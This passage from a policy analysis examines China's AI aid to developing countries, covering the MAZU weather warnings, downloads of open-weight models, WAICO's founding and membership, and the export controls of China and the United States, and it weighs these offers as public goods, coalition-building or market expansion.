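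These specifications don't measure benefits. A detailed forecast can still be wrong, and a correct one won't save lives if the warning arrives late or people ignore it. When Feng and Zhang wrote, version 2.0 was not yet working in Djibouti, and the Chinese side expected it to start by the end of 2026. Version 1.0 had already been in the country for a year, long enough to compare its warnings with the weather that followed. Feng and Zhang, who write for the state-owned Global Times, don't make this comparison. They also don't explain how the two countries divide the work of running the system, or who will pay for repairs.

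Comments from outside China express hopes for the future. China Daily's *中国“普惠”理念推动弥合全球智能发展鸿沟* (2026) quotes a senior meteorologist at Kenya's weather service, who expects closer cooperation with China to improve African forecasting considerably. This is an expert's prediction about cooperation in general, not a finding about MAZU. China could make the 30-country pledge much more informative by publishing forecast scores from Djibouti before it expands the system.

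### Models that anyone can download

Chinese officials often present open-weight models as part of the country's help for the Global South, but private companies build most of the best-known ones and decide whether to release them. Download counts for these models are much larger than any of the figures for the government programmes. *开放协作托举人工智能普惠发展* (2026), a November report in the state newspaper Economic Daily, puts worldwide downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion. Alibaba's Qwen family of more than 470 models accounts for over 4 billion of them.

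Ten billion is more than the world's population, so these totals can't be counts of users. A developer who tries five versions of a model adds five downloads, and automated systems may fetch the same files repeatedly. The totals also can't show how much of the use is in developing countries. The newspaper reports that developers in Africa and Latin America use Qwen to overcome language barriers and build local applications, but it gives no figure for how many do.

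Individual cases are more informative. An engineer at Thailand's Big Data Institute told People's Daily (*促进普惠包容发展 共享亚太合作成果*, 2026) that Thailand builds its own models on top of Chinese ones, adding local data, language and industry knowledge. Singapore's national AI programme has adopted a Chinese open model as a base for Southeast Asian languages, though Singapore is a rich country. Azamat Karamatov, who heads a state-backed technology park in Uzbekistan, told Feng and Zhang that open models help start-ups and universities build products faster. All these accounts come from Chinese state media, but the Thai and Singaporean projects are specific enough for others to check.

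The best Chinese open-weight models are close behind the best closed models, which people can use only through the owner's service, so quality is no longer the main obstacle. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and outside testers rated it about level with leading American models, according to Feng and Zhang. Moonshot charged $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

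Running such a model independently is much harder than downloading it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly ten high-end AI chips just to load the model. The user also needs steady electricity, cooling and engineers to maintain the machines. *分化的南方*, a Fudan University report on the Global South and AI governance (Cai and Guan, 2026), treats computing power and chips as the threshold for taking part at all.

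A university that can't afford this has two cheaper options. It can pay to use the model over the internet, which requires a reliable connection and usually means sending data abroad. Or it can use one of the small open models, some of which fit on a laptop. These are good enough for many tasks, but Kimi K3's test results don't apply to them.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* lists four foundations that a country needs for AI: connectivity, computing power, "context" (data, algorithms and applications) and skills. A free model supplies the algorithm, which is only one part of context. It can also help people develop skills if they already have electricity, a computer and enough training to experiment.

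### How to tell whether capacity lasts

Training places, handovers and downloads are outputs, which show that China or a Chinese company supplied something. Lasting capacity means that people in the recipient country can keep using, changing and governing AI after the supplier leaves. Developing countries have asked for this. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the summary of the UN's 2026 dialogue stresses moving beyond access to the ability to develop, shape and govern AI. Speaking to China Daily, the founder of an African foreign-affairs centre asked for African algorithms and research centres as well as access to the newest technology.

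Most of the evidence would be cheap to collect:

| Output | What would show lasting capacity |
|---|---|
| training places | how many trainees still work on AI two years later, and which rules or systems they helped to produce |
| cooperation centres | hours of computing time that local researchers used, and whether local staff run the centre |
| MAZU handovers | missed events, false alarms and warning times compared with the old forecasts; repairs and updates by local staff |
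| model downloads | local services in regular use, their accuracy in local languages, and whether local teams can adapt the models |

Thailand's language models come closest to lasting capacity among these examples, because Thai engineers are doing the adapting. But Thailand already had a national data institute and people with the right skills. A country without them would need much more from China than a free model, and 38 training places over five years are unlikely to be enough.

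## Is China offering a different way to govern AI, and whom does it serve?

The main difference between China's approach to AI governance and those of the United States and Europe is that China's official texts treat unequal access to AI as a governance problem alongside safety. They also leave each government to write its own rules. Many developing countries welcome this approach, which also helps Chinese companies find customers and Beijing find diplomatic partners. China has founded an international organization in Shanghai to carry the work forward, but published accounts of it describe no power to regulate.

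### China's position in its own texts

Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In it, China said all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others. It also said that anyone supplying AI abroad should respect the sovereignty and laws of the country where people use it. China supported testing AI according to its level of risk and holding talks at the UN about an international body to govern it.

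The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) expands these principles into 13 points on subjects including computing infrastructure, open-source software, data, energy use, technical standards and safety. The plan names the UN as the "main channel" for governance and backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. It repeatedly calls for respect for national sovereignty. Applied to technology, this is usually called digital sovereignty, meaning a state's claim to control the data, infrastructure and rules of the digital systems used on its territory.

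The case for treating access as a governance problem is that if a few countries and companies own the best chips and models, they decide the prices, the terms of use and which languages the models handle well. A government with no engineers or computers of its own can attend every UN meeting and still have little influence over the systems its citizens use. Sun (2026), who coordinates AI affairs at the foreign ministry, made this argument on its behalf in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, warning against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolize AI resources.

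But the argument is about equality between states, and a government that gains more control over AI can use it to serve its citizens or to watch them. The 2025 plan has passages on privacy, bias and the interests of women and children, but it never mentions human rights, which Resolution 78/311 mentions several times.

This plan gives more space to safety than the 2024 Action Plan did. China calls for prompt risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, shared information about threats and ways to trace misuse. China also proposes a platform for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments, so that a test done in one country would count in another. This could spare a small country the cost of building its own laboratory. It could also help Chinese companies export if most of the tests took place in China. As in the earlier texts, China sets no deadlines and assigns nobody to do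 the work.

### How American and European policy differ

The United States now both promotes and controls AI exports. In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" export packages of American chips, models, security tools and applications. One stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The United States therefore competes with China for many of the same customers, and is more open about it.

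The controls mostly concern chips. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors. According to a reporter's question at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing of 17 November 2026, exporters will need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, because of a higher risk that they will end up in China. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security". For the five countries, the rule is a practical example of the danger described in China's texts, since a decision in Washington can delay a data centre in Jakarta. The American concern about diversion is also reasonable if chips do reach restricted Chinese buyers through third countries.

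Risk-based governance starts from the harm a system might do. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans a few uses outright, requires testing and documentation for high-risk systems, and fines companies that break the rules. Such a law can protect people from bad products, but it doesn't give a hospital in Togo access to useful AI. China's proposals address that lack of access and rely on Togo's own regulators to protect people.

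The two approaches can coexist. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a British summit in 2023, and it regulates generative AI at home. Sun said in August 2026 that some models can reportedly attack critical infrastructure, and that countries must work together to prevent misuse. But the Chinese texts ask governments to cooperate on safety and do not require it, whereas the European law binds companies.

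### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said then that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) notes that no country had formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony a year later. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement.

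The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organization that promotes cooperation and "global governance" on AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It covers only civilian AI. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, writes that the Council elects its chair at an annual meeting with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

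By July 2026 the drafting of guidelines had lost its place at the front. Xinhua listed three areas of work:

- AI capacity-building, through training, joint research and exchanges on policy
- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, along with "AI+" projects and open-source software
- support for the UN, including the Global Digital Compact and the Sustainable Development Goals

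The same report assured governments that joining would not affect their cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" restrictions on their AI development. This makes joining easier but also suggests that members should not expect strict common rules. WAICO's best route to influence is probably technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonizing standards and making systems work together among WAICO's main functions. If members voluntarily adopt common specifications for data or software, those choices can shape what they buy for years.

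China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026. Guo confirmed this at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing on 9 November and said WAICO had 38 founding members. He said China was "taking the lead" in ratifying and would keep working towards the organization's "physical operation", so WAICO was evidently not yet fully running.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's list from August 2026 has 37 of the 38 members, and Guo did not name the other.

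| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined by early August |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
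| Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese government centre estimates that the 37 countries contain nearly half of the world's population, SESEC reports. The share is closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 percent of the group's population. The list includes no European Union members, and it also lacks the United States, Britain, Japan and several large developing countries, including India, Nigeria, Egypt and Mexico. India is the only one of the five original BRICS members not on the list, as Vajiram & Ravi's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), an Indian exam guide, notes.

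Leaders who came to Shanghai for WAICO's launch praised the organization. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it would "profoundly shape" global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026). Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, wanted an AI future "respectful of national sovereignty". In *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, Karachi columnist Hasan Muhammad (2026) saw the end of "unilateral governance" and the start of something more representative. Chinese state media published all these views, and the two leaders were guests at a Chinese event, so the views are better evidence of what supporters want than of how developing countries in general feel.

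Thailand did not sign, although its prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, thanked China for its work on AI governance, including WAICO, and said that emerging economies must contribute to AI's future instead of only consuming technology from elsewhere. In November Wang Yi invited "more Mekong countries" to join, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing of 5 November 2026. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam had already joined, so the invitation can only have been for Thailand. Thai engineers already build on Chinese open-weight models, which does not require their government to join WAICO.

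### Does WAICO compete with the UN?

The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarize research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for all UN members, first took place in 2026. Neither runs training courses or supplies technology, so most of WAICO's planned work would add to theirs.

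Guterres publicly supported the new organization. He attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). In the same speech, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needs a say. WAICO is open to any state, but about four-fifths of the UN's members have not joined. His support is political and gives WAICO no role in the UN system.

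China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese business outlet Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape technology governance "outside the United Nations system". This is legally correct, because WAICO has its own treaty and Council. Whether it weakens the UN depends on how members use it. They could agree on a position in Shanghai and bring it to the Dialogue, as regional groups often do. Magliveras suggests that the UN could consult WAICO as an organization before the Dialogue meets. He adds that WAICO's work would have to be central if the UN asked the scientific panel to draft a legal instrument on AI. That request is unlikely, since the panel's job is to assess evidence without prescribing policy.

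Competition is most likely over standards. In its 2025 plan, China backed the established international standards bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. WAICO will strengthen those bodies if it helps its poorer members take part in them. But if it writes its own specifications first, members may come to those bodies with the main choices already made.

### A public good, a coalition or a market?

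Chinese officials call their AI offers "international public goods". In economics, a public good is something, such as a lighthouse, that nobody can be excluded from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The official label is one of three plausible readings of China's policy, and each leads to different predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts | What would count against it |
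|---|---|---|
| public good | China shares things that anyone can use, including its rivals and countries that buy nothing | access that depends on politics or payment |
| coalition-building | China recruits governments, rewards those that join and seeks their support at the UN | equal treatment of members and non-members; members that vote against China's wishes without penalty |
| market expansion | help goes where there are customers and leads to contracts for Chinese companies | steady help for countries too poor to buy much; projects that use non-Chinese suppliers |

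Open-weight models come closest to the economist's definition of a public good. A developer in Nairobi can download one without leaving less for a developer in Lima, and once copies have spread, the company can't take them back. Licences may still restrict some uses, and the computers that run the models are not free. Access to newer models also depends on companies continuing to publish the weights. Alibaba did not release those of its large Qwen3-Max in 2025.

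Training places and hosted services fit the definition badly. They may be generous and useful, but they are aid or commerce. Each official who takes one of China's 5,000 training places leaves one fewer for others, and the organizers choose whom to invite. The provider of a hosted model, which customers use over the internet, can charge for it, limit each customer's use or close an account.

China's effort to recruit members supports the coalition reading. Wang raised WAICO at a regional meeting that also dealt with trade, crime and floods, which shows that Beijing cares about the number of members. But the coalition is loose. Zambia, which leads the Group of Friends with China, abstained on Russia's UN draft about AI in November 2026, although Zambia and Russia are both founding members of WAICO. China also hasn't limited its help to members. It gave its MAZU weather-warning system to Djibouti,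 which is not on SESEC's list, but Djibouti hosts a Chinese naval base, so China had other reasons to help.

The market reading explains why WAICO's plans include matching supply with demand. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, so Chinese companies would probably provide much of the supply. But the market reading doesn't explain the membership of Lesotho or Dominica, which will never be large customers. It also only partly explains the free release of models. A company can gain from giving a model away, because developers who learn to use it may later pay for cloud computing or support. So far, there is no public record of contracts arising from WAICO against which to test this reading.

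All three motives can operate at once, in different proportions for each offer. Open-weight models are mostly a public good with commercial benefits for the companies that release them, while WAICO looks more like a coalition that also promotes trade.

### Rules, dependence and surveillance

Critics argue that China separates capacity-building from regulation, so governments receive AI before they can control it. Defenders reply that a country with too few doctors or weather forecasters may reasonably want working tools before a complete AI law. China's 2025 plan also counts governance as part of capacity, and its workshops for foreign officials taught regulation. This defence is only partly convincing, because a week-long workshop does not create a regulator and China doesn't require recipients to have one. A health ministry could install a diagnostic system that nobody in the country is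 able to check for errors.

The worry is that countries will come to depend on Chinese suppliers for repairs and updates, and on the prices those suppliers set. Governments can reduce this risk by using several suppliers. A ministry that relied only on American chips and models would also be dependent, and the American licence rule gives governments a good reason to diversify. Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil are all subject to that rule and are founding members of WAICO.

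Open-weight models reduce dependence on China because a local team can keep running its copy if relations deteriorate, or switch to another model at modest cost. The rest of the system, such as a data centre, a cloud contract or a weather terminal with its own chip, is much harder to replace, and a small country may not have the money or engineers to maintain two systems. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open structure will bring real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". That risk is greatest in countries that lack the expertise to compare suppliers.

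The evidence on surveillance is older and comes from company sales. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology in 63 countries and American companies in 32. The Wall Street Journal reported the same year that employees of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Huawei denied it.

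Many governments want cameras and face recognition to fight crime or to control their opponents, and could also buy them from American, Japanese or European companies. This weakens the claim that China is pushing surveillance on unwilling countries, but a choice of suppliers doesn't protect the people being watched. Open models may make things worse for them, because a security service can adapt one without any company monitoring how it is used.

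It is less clear that China's AI training spreads surveillance practices. None of the public accounts of the workshops mentions surveillance techniques. There is still reason to look more closely, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which helped write lessons for one course, also oversees internet censorship. A Fudan University researcher also listed urban security systems in Pakistan among examples of China's AI cooperation. Publishing the course materials would let outsiders check.

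### China's own export controls

On 16 October 2026, the same day as the American chip rule, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

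The draft export controls are awkward for a government that has asked others to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Guo accused the United States of abusing export controls in November, a month after China began consulting on its own. China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. That aim is legitimate and consistent with the safety passages in China's texts, but China rejects similar national-security arguments when the United States makes them.

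The exemption protects the models that developing countries have already downloaded, which are the part of China's offer closest to a public good. Future releases are less certain, because officials could delay or refuse a licence even under a simplified procedure. The draft's rules are loosest for hosted services, where the supplier keeps the model and can cut off access. A government that wanted to run a restricted model in its own data centre, under its own laws, would have to wait for Beijing's approval.
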